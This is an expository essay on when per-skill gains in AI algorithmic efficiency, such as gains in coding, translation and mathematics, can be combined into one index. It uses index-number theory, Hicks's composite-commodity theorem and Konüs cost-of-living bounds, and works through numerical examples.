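# When gains in separate AI skills can be combined into a single index

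## Per-skill gains and what a single index must preserve

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods and data used to train AI systems, as distinct from growth in the computing power used for training. Researchers usually measure it by choosing a level of performance and dividing the compute an older method needs to reach it by the compute a newer method needs. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

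A new method might save more compute on some tasks than on others, for example by halving the compute needed for good translation but dividing the compute needed for good coding by thirty. Forecasts of AI progress nevertheless tend to use one number. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls around tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Such a figure already combines many skills. Economists have studied when one number can replace a list of quantities without losing information, and most of their theory applies to AI once we specify what the quantities are and what "losing information" would mean.

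Test scores measure progress across tasks poorly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that scores come in incompatible units (percentages, chess-style ratings, points for translation quality) and that equal steps within one unit can represent very different amounts of progress. Moving from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, for example, is much harder than moving from 89% to 94%. Compute has the same unit whatever the task. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, likened adjusting compute for algorithmic progress to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. But an inflation rate depends on which basket of goods is priced, which suggests that a single index of AI progress would similarly depend on which tasks it includes.

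Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later image networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 neural network whose success at recognising objects in photographs set off the current wave of interest in such networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of later networks and recorded how much compute each had used when it first reached that accuracy. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much compute. On this measure, training efficiency doubled every 16 months. Cheaper hardware gave a further gain of roughly 11 times over the same years.

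The 44× gain is less certain than it looks. Hernandez and Brown calculate that it would have been 30× if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. The figure is an even less certain guide to gains in other skills. The techniques they credit for the saving, such as sparser networks and automated search over network designs, are not specific to photographs, which is some reason to expect savings elsewhere. But they looked only at tasks in which the field had invested heavily and agreed that it had made large progress, and they acknowledged that the same techniques might save little on certain reasoning tasks. More ImageNet data would not have shown the gain in a skill such as coding, because a network trained to label photographs has no coding performance to record.

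### The gain on one skill

A skill here means a kind of task, such as coding or translation, on which a system's performance can be measured separately. For each skill, we can plot performance against training compute, on a scale where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. For any given method, performance rises with compute. A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, so its curve lies further left. Shifting the curve left by a fixed distance divides the compute needed by a fixed factor, and that factor is the gain.

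We can also measure the vertical distance between the curves, which is how much higher the new curve is at the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The horizontal distance is the natural candidate for comparing skills because it is always a ratio of compute, while the vertical distance is in whatever units the performance measure uses.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the horizontal distance its usual name, the compute-equivalent gain. Their method is to train a system with compute $C$, apply the new technique, and record its performance. The next step is to estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method, trained as efficiently as possible, would have needed to do equally well. The gain is $C'/C$.

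For several skills, number them $i = 1, 2, \dots$ and write $f_i(C)$ for the performance that the old method reaches on skill $i$ with compute $C$. A system trained by the new method with the same compute then performs at level

$$s_i = f_i(g_i C),$$

where $g_i$ is the per-skill gain. In words: on skill $i$, the new system does as well as an old-method system with $g_i$ times the compute. To get $g_i$ out of data, one runs the old curve backwards, from the performance observed to the compute that would have produced it:

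$$g_i = \frac{f_i^{-1}(s_i)}{C}.$$

Researchers do this routinely. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a change to the way language models represent the order of words. It trains models of several sizes with and without the change, joins the baseline results into a curve of prediction error against compute, and uses that curve to find how much more compute the baseline would need to match the changed models. When the sizes are ten or more times apart in compute, straight lines between the measured points overestimate the gain, because the true curve lies below them and the baseline therefore looks worse than it is.

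The recipe also works only if the old method's performance keeps rising with compute until it matches the new system's. If it levels off before then, $g_i$ is undefined, an edge case that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cover in the formal definitions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They also state the gain in the opposite direction, as how much less compute the new method needs to match an old system, which Hernandez and Brown had measured for AlexNet. In his essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho points out that people often conflate scaling the old method up with scaling the new one down, and that the two can give different answers. They agree in the formula above because $g_i$ is a constant. If it is 4, the new method with 100 units of compute matches the old with 400, and the new with 25 matches the old with 100. Some real gains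 change with the amount of compute, and the formula needs amending for those.

The per-skill gain $g_i$ includes savings from both better network designs and better training data. Better data shifts the curve in the same way as better designs and may account for a large share of the shift, even though the phrase "algorithmic progress" suggests design alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 with public datasets from roughly the same years. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion word-pieces, taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to far larger and more carefully filtered scrapes of the web. Patel and Han write that a naive reading of their result would credit most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 to data.

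Multiplying physical compute by the gain gives effective compute, $g_i C$, which is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to do the same job. The idea is attractive because it puts hardware, spending and ideas on one scale. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet up to 2018. In an early use of the idea, they multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

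However, their examples of the largest runs were systems that played Go and the video game Dota 2, together with language systems, while the 25 came from labelling photographs. They called the estimate speculative and argued that 25 was probably too low for these systems, partly because their few figures for translation and games showed faster gains. That may well be right, but it depends on how one skill's gain relates to another's, which the multiplication leaves out because the $g$ in "effective compute" no longer has a subscript to identify the skill.

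### Three skills and one training run

Suppose one developer uses a new method that brings gains of 2× in translation, 4× in mathematics and 32× in coding, while another uses a method that brings 4× in all three. Both train with 100 units of compute.

| Skill | Gain, uneven case | Effective compute | Gain, even case | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2× | 200 | 4× | 400 |
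| Mathematics | 4× | 400 | 4× | 400 |
| Coding | 32× | 3,200 | 4× | 400 |

The physical compute $C$ has no subscript in $s_i = f_i(g_i C)$ because one training run produces one system with all its skills. Under the old method, more compute improves all three skills together, each along its own curve. In the even case, the new system matches an old-method system trained with 400 units on every skill, so "effective compute of 400" describes it completely. The uneven system matches no old-method system, since a run of 200 units would equal its translation but code far worse, and one of 3,200 would equal its coding but translate far better. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about single benchmarks, warning that a gain of 5 on one of them need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas extra training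 compute tends to help with nearly everything.

The uneven case can still be reduced to a single number. An index is any rule that turns the list of gains into one number, usually some kind of average. Its weights $w_i$ are non-negative, sum to one, and set how much each skill counts. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 2, 4 and 32 is about 12.7. Whether this number loses anything depends on what the index is for, and people who ask for an index "without loss" can want at least three different things.

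### Three meanings of "without loss"

One requirement is weight independence, which means that every choice of weights gives the same index value, so nobody has to argue about the weights. In the even case, a translator who puts no weight on coding and a programmer who puts no weight on translation both get 4. In the uneven case, the translator gets 2 and the programmer gets 32.

A second requirement is recoverability: a reader who knows the physical compute and the old method's curves can work out the level of every skill from the index alone. If the index is 4 and the reader knows that the gains are equal, they can look up what the old method achieved with 400 units on each skill. They cannot do this with an index of 12.7 from unequal gains, because gains of 2, 4 and 32 give the same index as gains of 32, 4 and 2.

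In that example, an index of 4 reveals all three gains because we know they are equal. Without that knowledge, 4 could also be the average of 2, 4 and 6. Recoverability therefore depends on which lists of gains could have occurred, which distinguishes it from weight independence. Suppose that gains always followed the pattern $t, t^2, t^5$, where $t$ is the general state of the art. The uneven example fits this pattern with $t = 2$. Any average with known weights rises as $t$ rises, so its value determines $t$, and $t$ determines all three gains. The translator and the programmer would still disagree about the index, but either one's number would be enough to reconstruct the list.

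The third and most modest demand is sufficiency for a purpose. An index is sufficient if it carries everything about the skills that matters for one stated outcome, so that two systems with the same index value always produce the same outcome, however much they differ otherwise. For a firm that sells only translations, the translation gain of 2 is a sufficient index, even though it doesn't measure coding.

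A less trivial case comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which examines when AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. One version of its model separates "narrow" capability, which helps find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into further algorithmic progress, so it is the only kind that appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. An index of narrow capability would therefore be enough for that question, but it could badly mislead anyone who used it to forecast economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean separation a strong simplification and say that a narrow acceleration might plausibly include much of mathematics and coding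 as well. In that case, narrow capability is itself a bundle of skills, and an index of it would need a rule for combining them.

The three demands need different conditions. Weight independence depends only on the observed gains, so one can check it by looking at the list. Recoverability depends on the whole range of lists that could have occurred. Sufficiency depends on the outcome, particularly on how the skills combine to produce it, which no measurement of gains can reveal. If the outcome depends only on skill levels, recoverability implies sufficiency, because anyone who can reconstruct those levels can work out the outcome. Sufficiency does not imply recoverability, as the translation firm shows. A critic who points out that coding has gained 32× and translation 2× has therefore shown that weight independence fails, but would need a further argument to show that a single number is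 useless for a particular purpose.

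## Why equal gains make the choice of weights irrelevant

If all skills gain equally, the gain in the index does not depend on the weights. If any weights are allowed, equal gains are also the only case where this is true. Both claims have short proofs, which also show how far apart two indices can be when the gains differ.

Take the weighted arithmetic average, $\sum_i w_i g_i$. If every gain $g_i$ equals the same number $g$, then

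$$\sum_i w_i g_i = g\sum_i w_i = g,$$

because the weights sum to one. The weighted geometric average raises each gain to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the gains and converting back. The weights drop out of it in the same way:

$$\prod_i g_i^{w_i} = g^{\sum_i w_i} = g.$$

When the gains are equal, people don't need to agree on the formula either. The proof works for any formula that returns $g$ when all its entries are $g$, a property mathematicians call idempotency. The median has this property, but a plain sum doesn't, because three gains of 4 would give 12. An "average" whose weights add up to 1.2 doesn't have it either, because it would give 4.8.

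Conversely, suppose every choice of weights gives the same index value. One allowed choice puts all the weight on translation, so the index equals the translation gain. Another puts all the weight on coding, so the index equals the coding gain. The two gains are therefore equal, and the same argument works for any other pair of skills.

The converse holds even if we exclude implausible weightings, such as an index of general progress with all its weight on translation. Moving a small share $\delta$ of the weight from skill $i$ to skill $j$ changes the logarithm of the geometric average by $\delta(\log g_j - \log g_i)$, which is zero only if the two gains are equal. If small shifts between every pair of skills leave the index unchanged, all the gains must be equal. Agreement between two or three particular weightings is much weaker evidence that the gains are equal, because it can happen by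 chance.

### Two tests from price statistics

Economists first met this problem with prices. If bread rises by 5% and fuel by 40%, a statistical office has to publish one inflation rate. The IMF's *Axiomatic and Stochastic Approaches to Index Number Theory*, a chapter in a manual on producer prices, traces the argument over weights back more than two centuries. In a work of 1764, Carli gave every price ratio the same weight. Arthur Young recommended in 1812 that goods should count according to their importance, and in 1901 Correa Moylan Walsh examined the problem that a good's importance can change between the two periods being compared. Because no formula was obviously right, economists began listing tests that a sensible formula should pass.

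The proportionality test concerns the case in which every price changes by the same factor. Diewert (2020), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, credits it to Walsh and to the American economist Irving Fisher. Write $p$ for the list of prices in the earlier period, and $q^0$ and $q^1$ for the quantities people bought in the two periods. If every price is $\lambda$ times as high in the later period, a price index $P$ must satisfy

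$$P(p, \lambda p, q^0, q^1) = \lambda,$$

whatever the quantities were. When $\lambda = 1$, no price has changed and the index must equal 1.

The mean-value test also covers unequal changes. It requires the index to lie between the smallest and largest individual price ratios. Diewert regards this as essential because a price index is meant to be some sort of average of those ratios.

Both tests have versions for quantities, which suit AI better because effective compute is a quantity and each gain $g_i$ is a ratio of two such quantities. O'Donnell (2026), in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, makes proportionality an axiom: if one list of quantities is $\lambda$ times another, the index comparing them must equal $\lambda$. Applied to effective compute, the axiom means that equal gains of $g$ must produce an index of $g$. The mean-value test becomes

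$$\min_i g_i \;\le\; I \;\le\; \max_i g_i,$$

where $I$ is the index.

Any index that passes the mean-value test also passes the proportionality test. If all the gains equal $g$, the smallest and largest are both $g$, so the index must also equal $g$. *On the formal definition of average function for interval data* (2026) gives this argument and attributes the underlying definition to Cauchy, under which a function is an average if its value always lies between the smallest and largest entries.

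The converse also requires the index to be monotone, as *Weakly monotone averaging functions* (2014) points out. This means that a higher gain on one skill never lowers the index. Monotonicity is enough because reducing every gain to the smallest one cannot raise the index, and by proportionality the index then equals that smallest gain. The original index was therefore at least as large as the smallest gain. Raising every gain to the largest one shows in the same way that the index is at most the largest gain.

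The argument fails without monotonicity. Weights of 2 and −1 sum to one and combine two equal gains of $g$ into $2g - g = g$, as the proportionality test requires. But they combine gains of 32 and 2 into 62, which is more than either skill gained. An index therefore needs weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

O'Donnell concludes that no index is uniquely correct, because many formulas and weighting systems satisfy all six of his axioms. The weights can come from market prices, shares of revenue or cost, or a statistical procedure that uses no economic information. All of these give the same answer when the quantities change by the same proportion, but can differ otherwise.

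### What unequal gains do to the index

In the uneven case of 2×, 4× and 32×, the mean-value test allows any index from 2 to 32, and some choice of weights produces each value in that range. If we start with all the weight on translation and gradually move it to coding, the geometric average rises smoothly from 2 to 32. Someone who wanted to report a tenfold gain could put about 58% of the weight on coding and 42% on translation. Readers therefore can't check a claim that a method brings a tenfold gain until its author states the weights.

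Once gains differ, the choice of formula matters too. One good reason to average logarithms is the time reversal test, which requires a backward comparison to give the reciprocal of the forward one. Diewert (2026) notes in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes* that the equally weighted arithmetic average fails this test whenever the quantities have not changed in proportion. In the example, it gives a gain of about 12.7 from the old method to the new. From the new method back to the old, the ratios are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32, and their average is about 0.26. Multiplying the two averages gives 3.3, so a developer who adopted the new method and then abandoned it would appear to have improved more than threefold. The geometric average, which averages logarithms, gives about 6.3 in one direction and its exact reciprocal in the other.

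A related test, circularity, matters to anyone who combines yearly gains into a figure for several years. It requires the index for 2023 to 2025 to equal the index for 2023 to 2024 multiplied by the index for 2024 to 2025. In his 2020 paper, Diewert proves that a price index can satisfy circularity and a few mild conditions, including proportionality and monotonicity, only if it is a weighted geometric average with constant weights. The proof doesn't determine what those weights should be. He also warns that constant weights can stop being representative if prices and spending patterns both diverge over time. An AI index with weights from 2019 would similarly be unrepresentative if people had since begun using AI mainly for coding.

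For a geometric index, we can calculate exactly what a disagreement about weights does. If one person uses weights $w_i$ and another uses $v_i$, then

$$\log I_w - \log I_v = \sum_i (w_i - v_i)\log g_i.$$

Suppose the first person cares most about translation and the second cares most about coding. Logarithms to base 2 keep the numbers simple.

| Skill | Gain | $\log_2 g_i$ | $w_i$ | $v_i$ | $(w_i - v_i)\log_2 g_i$ |
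|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2× | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics | 4× | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Coding | 32× | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 1 | 1 | −1.2 |

The first person's index is $2^{2.1}$, or about 4.3×, and the second person's is $2^{3.3}$, or about 9.8×. The indexes differ by a factor of $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3, although both people accept the same three measurements. Mathematics doesn't contribute to the difference because both people give it the same weight.

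Doubling all three gains would double both indices and leave the factor of 2.3 unchanged, because the differences in weights sum to zero and anything common to all skills cancels. Only the relative gains matter. If two people's weights differ by moving a share $\delta$ of the total from some skills to others, their indices can differ by a factor of at most

$$\left(\frac{\max_i g_i}{\min_i g_i}\right)^{\delta}.$$

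Here the two people disagree about 30% of the weight, and the largest gain is 16 times the smallest, so the limit is $16^{0.3}$, again about 2.3. The example reaches the limit because all the disputed weight moves from the skill with the smallest gain to the one with the largest.

Measured gains will never be exactly equal, but the choice of weights still matters little if they are close. If the gains on all skills lay between 4.0 and 4.4, changing the weights could move the index by at most 10%. That is probably less than the error in measuring the gains, so the weights would hardly be worth arguing about.

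### When a disagreement about weights is harmless

Two people can also use different weights, face unequal gains and still get the same index. Suppose a third person gives translation 0.2, mathematics 0.7 and coding 0.1. Compared with the first person, this one puts 0.3 less on translation, 0.4 more on mathematics and 0.1 less on coding. The gap is

$$-0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0,$$

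so both get 4.3×. The third person gives less weight to the skill that improved least and also less to the one that improved most, and the two effects cancel.

The general condition involves covariance, which measures whether two lists of numbers tend to be high and low in the same places. Stuvel's *Von Bortkiewicz Formulae* (1989) describes how the statistician Bortkiewicz applied it to price indices in 1923. Bortkiewicz compared the index that uses the earlier period's basket of goods with the one that uses the later period's, and showed that the relative gap between them depends on the weighted covariance between price changes and quantity changes. Von der Lippe's *Covariances and relationships between price indices* (2012) extends the theorem to other pairs of indices.

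The same idea applies to gains in AI. The differences $w_i - v_i$ average to zero, so with $n$ skills the gap formula becomes

$$\log I_w - \log I_v = n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i - v_i,\ \log g_i).$$

The gap is zero exactly when the differences in weights are uncorrelated with the logarithms of the gains, but this applies only to the geometric average. The arithmetic average would give the first person 8.6 and the third 6.4, because their differences in weights are correlated with the gains themselves.

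An exact cancellation like this one is a coincidence when there are only three skills, but disagreements about weights should mostly cancel across hundreds of skills if they are unrelated to the gains and each person spreads the weight fairly evenly. Under those conditions, the typical gap between people's index values shrinks with the square root of the number of skills, so a list 100 times longer makes the gap about ten times smaller.

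But disagreements about weights may well be systematic. Software firms put extra weight on coding, and if AI developers work hardest on coding because those firms pay for it, the extra weight will fall on the skill that has improved most. Adding more skills to the list would not remove this correlation between weights and gains. The weights might also respond to the gains, since users who choose how to allocate compute can move it towards skills that now need less of it.

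Weights can change the rankings in published indices of test scores, although test scores are not compute gains. *Dual Exam* (2026) ranks AI agents by an index that weights every test item equally, then recalculates it with four domains weighted equally. GPT-6 Astra comes first both ways, with 31.26 and 32.48, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves from sixth to second. *Dual Exam* therefore treats its index as a measure of performance on the chosen tasks, not as a ranking of general ability.

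### Skills missing from the list

Even when every weighting gives the same index, that index covers only the skills on the list, so it may not measure AI progress in general. Suppose translation, mathematics and coding have each gained 4×, while legal drafting, which nobody measured, has gained 1.5×. Every index of the three measured skills equals 4. Including legal drafting with a quarter of the weight would lower the geometric average to about 3.1, and a larger weight would move it closer to 1.5.

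Leaving a skill out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing the list of skills already involves choosing weights. The people who choose the list may also favour skills already known for large progress, as Hernandez and Brown did.

*CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on interactive behavioural experiments, ranks its models in the same order under four sets of weights, one of which gives no weight to two of the score's three components. But when it averages only the sessions it classes as measurable, one model's score rises from 26.4 to 48.3 and some of the ranks depend on the weights. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the model Terra has a small lead over the model Luna on measures of positive effects, but dropping either of two benchmarks reverses their order.

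Equal gains can also become unequal when skills are divided more finely. A 4× gain in coding might combine a 16× gain in Python with no gain in COBOL, which many banks still use for old systems. A bank that wanted help only with COBOL would have gained nothing, even if translation, mathematics and coding all showed 4× gains.

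## The composite-commodity theorem applied to compute

Equal gains of 4× give an index of 4 under any weights, but this follows from how averages work and doesn't establish what the gain is worth to someone who uses AI. The composite-commodity theorem answers that question. John Hicks proved in *Value and Capital* (1946; first edition 1939) that if the prices of a group of goods always change in the same proportion, the group behaves like a single good.

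Hicks needed the theorem because his diagrams had room for only two goods, and he wanted to study the demand for one good, such as bread, by a consumer who also buys many others. He put bread on one axis and money to spend on everything else on the other. He defended this by comparing money to potatoes. A cook may roast some potatoes and boil the rest, but we can still ask how many potatoes someone would give up for a loaf. Similarly, we can treat money as one good even though it buys many different things, as long as their prices stay fixed.

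Wassily Leontief raised the underlying problem three years before the book appeared, in *Composite Commodities and the Problem of Index Numbers* (1936). He observed that a term such as "real wage" or "producer's goods" may be only a loose name for everything of a certain kind. Monetary theorists nevertheless wrote equations that treated these composites as having a definite quantity and price, as a single good does. Forecasters of AI progress make a similar assumption when they treat effective compute as one quantity. The composite-commodity theorem describes a case in which the assumption is correct.

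### How the proof works

Suppose a consumer buys amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the goods in a group. In a base period their prices are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and later all of these prices are multiplied by the same factor $\lambda$. Spending on the group is then

$$\sum_i \lambda a_i x_i = \lambda X, \qquad \text{where } X = \sum_i a_i x_i.$$

$X$ is what the same purchases would have cost in the base period. Spending on the group is therefore $\lambda$ times $X$, which has the same form as a price times a quantity.

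So far this is only bookkeeping. We also need to show that the consumer's choices treat $X$ as a quantity and $\lambda$ as its price. Let $z$ be the amount of some other good, $r$ its price, $M$ the consumer's income and $u$ the satisfaction that a set of purchases brings. For any $X$ and $z$, we can work out the most satisfying selection from the group that costs no more than $X$ at base prices:

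$$V(X, z) = \max_{x}\Big\{u(x_1, \dots, x_n, z) : \sum_i a_i x_i \le X\Big\}.$$

The consumer then has to choose $X$ and $z$ to make $V(X, z)$ as large as possible while satisfying

$$\lambda X + r z \le M.$$

Splitting the decision in this way leads to the same purchases as making it all at once, because a consumer who spent $X$ on an inferior selection could do better without spending more. The factor $\lambda$ appears only in the income constraint. The function $V$ depends on the base prices $a_i$, which are fixed, so it does not change with $\lambda$. The consumer therefore faces an ordinary choice between two goods, $X$ and $z$, with prices $\lambda$ and $r$.

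The proof also shows that the theorem fails if the prices in the group stop moving together. The $a_i$ then change, so the same $X$ gives a different amount of satisfaction than before and no longer measures the same thing.

Hicks took a longer route. He split the effect of a price rise into an income effect, which comes from the consumer being poorer, and a substitution effect, which comes from the consumer switching to things that are now relatively cheaper. Write $S_{ij}$ for the substitution effect on purchases of good $i$ when the price of good $j$ rises. When every price in the group rises in proportion, the substitution effect on the group depends on the sum

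$$\sum_i \sum_j p_i p_j S_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the price of good $i$. He proved that this sum is always negative, just as the corresponding term is for a single good. Two goods in the group may be substitutes, like tea and coffee, so that some individual terms in the sum are positive, but the total can't be.

That proof requires a smooth utility function, meaning that satisfaction changes without jumps or kinks as purchases change. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, proves a version for firms that doesn't require smoothness. The firm's technology replaces the consumer's preferences, and the aggregate is again $X$, spending on the group divided by the common price factor. Diewert points out that the method restricts the prices firms face but places no essential restriction on their technology. Similarly, the consumer version requires only that people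 choose the best selection they can afford and that their preferences don't change with $\lambda$.

The restriction on prices is severe, and economists knew this before the theorem existed. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had assumed that growth in the money supply raised all prices in proportion, apart from random fluctuations. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (Diewert 1988) recounts how economists came to reject this idea. Irving Fisher objected in 1911 that contracts hold some prices fixed while others move, and in 1930 John Maynard Keynes compiled price indices that diverged systematically. Hicks claimed only that relative prices may be steady enough for a particular problem, and he accepted that what counts as one commodity depends on the problem.

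Random departures from proportionality do less harm than lasting ones. Diewert's 1980 chapter shows, for one flexible formula for a firm's profits, that if relative prices fluctuate randomly around fixed proportions with a constant spread, the average error is the same in every period. When a statistician fits the relation between the aggregate and the firm's other inputs, the constant term absorbs that error, whereas a lasting change in the proportions shifts the relation.

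### Dividing a compute budget among tasks

To apply the theorem to AI, suppose a user has $B$ units of compute with which to run a trained system on various tasks. Each task of type $i$ needs $c_i$ units, and the user does $n_i$ of them. The user can afford any list of tasks that satisfies

$$\sum_i c_i n_i \le B.$$

The compute per task $c_i$ plays the part of a price. If a new method cuts every cost to a quarter, the condition becomes

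$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{4}\, n_i \le B, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \sum_i c_i n_i \le 4B.$$

The user can therefore do exactly what four times the budget would have allowed before the improvement. The algebra doesn't depend on the user's preferences, so the result holds for the translator, the programmer and even someone whose preferences are inconsistent.

Suppose a coding task takes 10 units of compute and a translation takes 2, and the user has a budget of 100 units. The user could do 10 coding tasks, 50 translations, or a mixture. After the change, a coding task takes 2.5 units and a translation takes 0.5, so the limits rise to 40 coding tasks or 200 translations. A budget of 400 units would have given the same limits under the original requirements.

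The 4 refers only to the user's budget, so the user won't necessarily do four times as much of everything or be four times as satisfied. People buy less of some goods as they get richer, and economists call these goods inferior. Hicks's example is margarine. Rough translations might be similar, if users with larger budgets replace them with careful ones.

So far the user has had a fixed amount of compute, and simple algebra was enough. The full theorem is useful when the user can also decide how much compute to buy. For example, a firm might divide its money between compute and human staff. If all the costs per task fall fourfold, the firm can treat AI work as one good whose price has fallen to a quarter. The quantity of that good is $X = 10 n_c + 2 n_t$, where $n_c$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of coding tasks and translations. The firm can plan with this single price whether it ends up spending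 more on compute or less.

### When coding gains more than translation

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a coding task 32-fold, from 10 units to about 0.31, but cuts the compute needed for a translation only twofold, from 2 units to 1. One user needs 5 coding tasks and 25 translations, and another needs 9 coding tasks and 5 translations. Under the old method, each user's tasks took their whole budget of 100 units.

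| | 5 coding, 25 translation | 9 coding, 5 translation |
|---|---|---|
| Old cost | 50 + 50 = 100 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| New cost | 1.6 + 25 = 26.6 | 2.8 + 5 = 7.8 |
| Gain | 3.8× | 12.8× |

No single multiple of the old budget matches what these users can now do. With 100 units, either user can do 100 translations, which used to take 200 units, or 320 coding tasks, which used to take 3,200. Before, 200 units would have been enough for only 20 coding tasks, and 3,200 would have been enough for 1,600 translations.

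Both figures in the table come from one formula. If $s_i$ is the share of the old budget that a user spent on skill $i$, and $g_i$ is the factor by which the cost of that skill has fallen, the gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i / g_i}.$$

This is a harmonic average, which gives the smallest gains the most influence. The first user had split the budget evenly, so the harmonic average of 32 and 2 is only 3.8, compared with an ordinary average of 17. It is this low because translation now takes up 25 of the 26.6 units that this user needs. Even if coding became free, the first user's gain would rise only to 4×, while the second user's would rise to 20×.

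The weights in this formula come from how each user divided a budget, so nobody has to judge how important coding is. But the weights differ between users, so an index built for one user will mislead another whose weights are different.

Economists have long known this problem from price statistics. According to Diewert's history, the earliest known calculation with a fixed basket of goods dates from 1707. William Fleetwood, the Bishop of Ely, used a basket of 5 quarters of wheat, 4 hogsheads of beer and 6 yards of cloth to compare what money was worth to Oxford students in 1460 and in his own day. In 1823 Joseph Lowe published sample budgets for cottagers and for the middle class, and noted that groups such as farmers and miners might need their own price indices.

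### Users who can change their plans

Most users would change their plan after such a shift in compute requirements. When coding takes less compute relative to translation, they can do more coding and less translation, and perhaps be just as satisfied with less compute than their old plan would take. A general definition of the gain has to allow for this substitution.

Konüs's *The Problem of the True Index of the Cost of Living* (1939), the English translation of a Russian paper of 1924, supplies the definition. Let $K(u, c)$ be the smallest amount of compute with which a user can reach satisfaction $u$ when the costs per task are $c$. If the costs were $c^0$ under the old method and are $c^1$ under the new one, the gain is

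$$G(u) = \frac{K(u, c^0)}{K(u, c^1)}.$$

The Konüs cost-of-living index divides the new cost by the old cost, so the gain is its reciprocal. If the cost of living falls to an eighth of its old level, the gain is 8×.

The two users in the table are a special case because they need coding and translation in fixed proportions. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, explains that such a consumer doesn't respond to relative prices. The cheapest plan stays the same, so pricing it at the new costs gives the true index.

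A second, more flexible user's satisfaction depends on the number of coding tasks multiplied by the number of translations. Under the old compute requirements, this user's best plan is the same as the first user's, 5 coding tasks and 25 translations, which gives a product of 125. Under the new requirements, 20 coding tasks and 6.25 translations give the same product for 12.5 units of compute, if we allow fractions of a task. The gain is 8×, compared with 3.8× for the user with fixed needs. Because the two users' old plans were identical, nobody could have predicted this difference from those plans.

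The flexible user's gain of 8× is also the equally weighted geometric average of 32 and 2. Diewert's history credits the general result to a 1926 paper by Konüs and S. S. Byushgens, which proves that a geometric average is exact for preferences of this kind if the weights are the shares of spending. Few scholars could read that paper until Diewert and Zelenyuk (2023) published a translation in *On the problem of the purchasing power of money*.

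### Limits on the gain

The gain lies between the smallest and largest per-skill gains, whatever the user's preferences. The proof uses only the definition of $K$ as a minimum.

Take the cheapest old plan for reaching satisfaction $u$. Every task in it now costs less by a factor of at least $g_{\min}$, the smallest gain. The plan as a whole therefore costs at most $K(u, c^0)/g_{\min}$ under the new method. The user may find something cheaper still, so

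$$K(u, c^1) \le \frac{K(u, c^0)}{g_{\min}}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad G(u) \ge g_{\min}.$$

The plan that needs the least compute under the new method uses $K(u, c^1)$. Under the old method, each task in that plan would take at most $g_{\max}$ times as much compute, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest gain, so the total would be at most $g_{\max} K(u, c^1)$. The best plan under the old method can't use more compute than that, so $G(u) \le g_{\max}$.

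If all the gains are equal, both limits are the same number and every user has that gain.

When the gains differ, we can narrow the range between the limits by looking at what users do. Dividing the compute a user's old plan needed before by the compute it needs now gives a lower limit on the gain at the old level of satisfaction, because a user who can adapt will do at least as well. The same ratio for the new plan gives an upper limit on the gain at the new level. Konüs proved both results, and Diewert's history lists Leontief's 1936 paper among other early works on such limits. The flexible user's best plan with 100 units of compute is now 160 coding tasks and 50 translations. That plan would have needed 1,700 units before, so the upper limit is 17×. The lower limit is 3.8×, and the true gain of 8× lies between them.

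Diewert's 2021 chapter recommends taking the geometric average of the two limits when they are fairly close. For this user, the average matches the true gain of 8×, but only because the budget is split evenly between coding and translation. A similarly flexible user who spends 90% of the budget on coding has a true gain of about 24×, while the limits are 12.8× and 29× and their geometric average is about 19×. Wu (2025), in *International Comparisons*, develops tighter limits than the classical ones to examine how well the indices used to compare incomes between countries reflect economic welfare.

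The gain can also depend on the level of satisfaction at which we measure it. Suppose a user needs exactly 25 translations and uses the rest of the compute for coding. With the old method, 100 units covered the translations and 5 coding tasks. The new method does the same work with 26.6 units, a gain of 3.8×. But with 100 units, the new method completes the translations and 240 coding tasks, which would have taken 2,450 units with the old method, a gain of 24.5×. The user's preferences and the compute each method needs per task are the same in both calculations.

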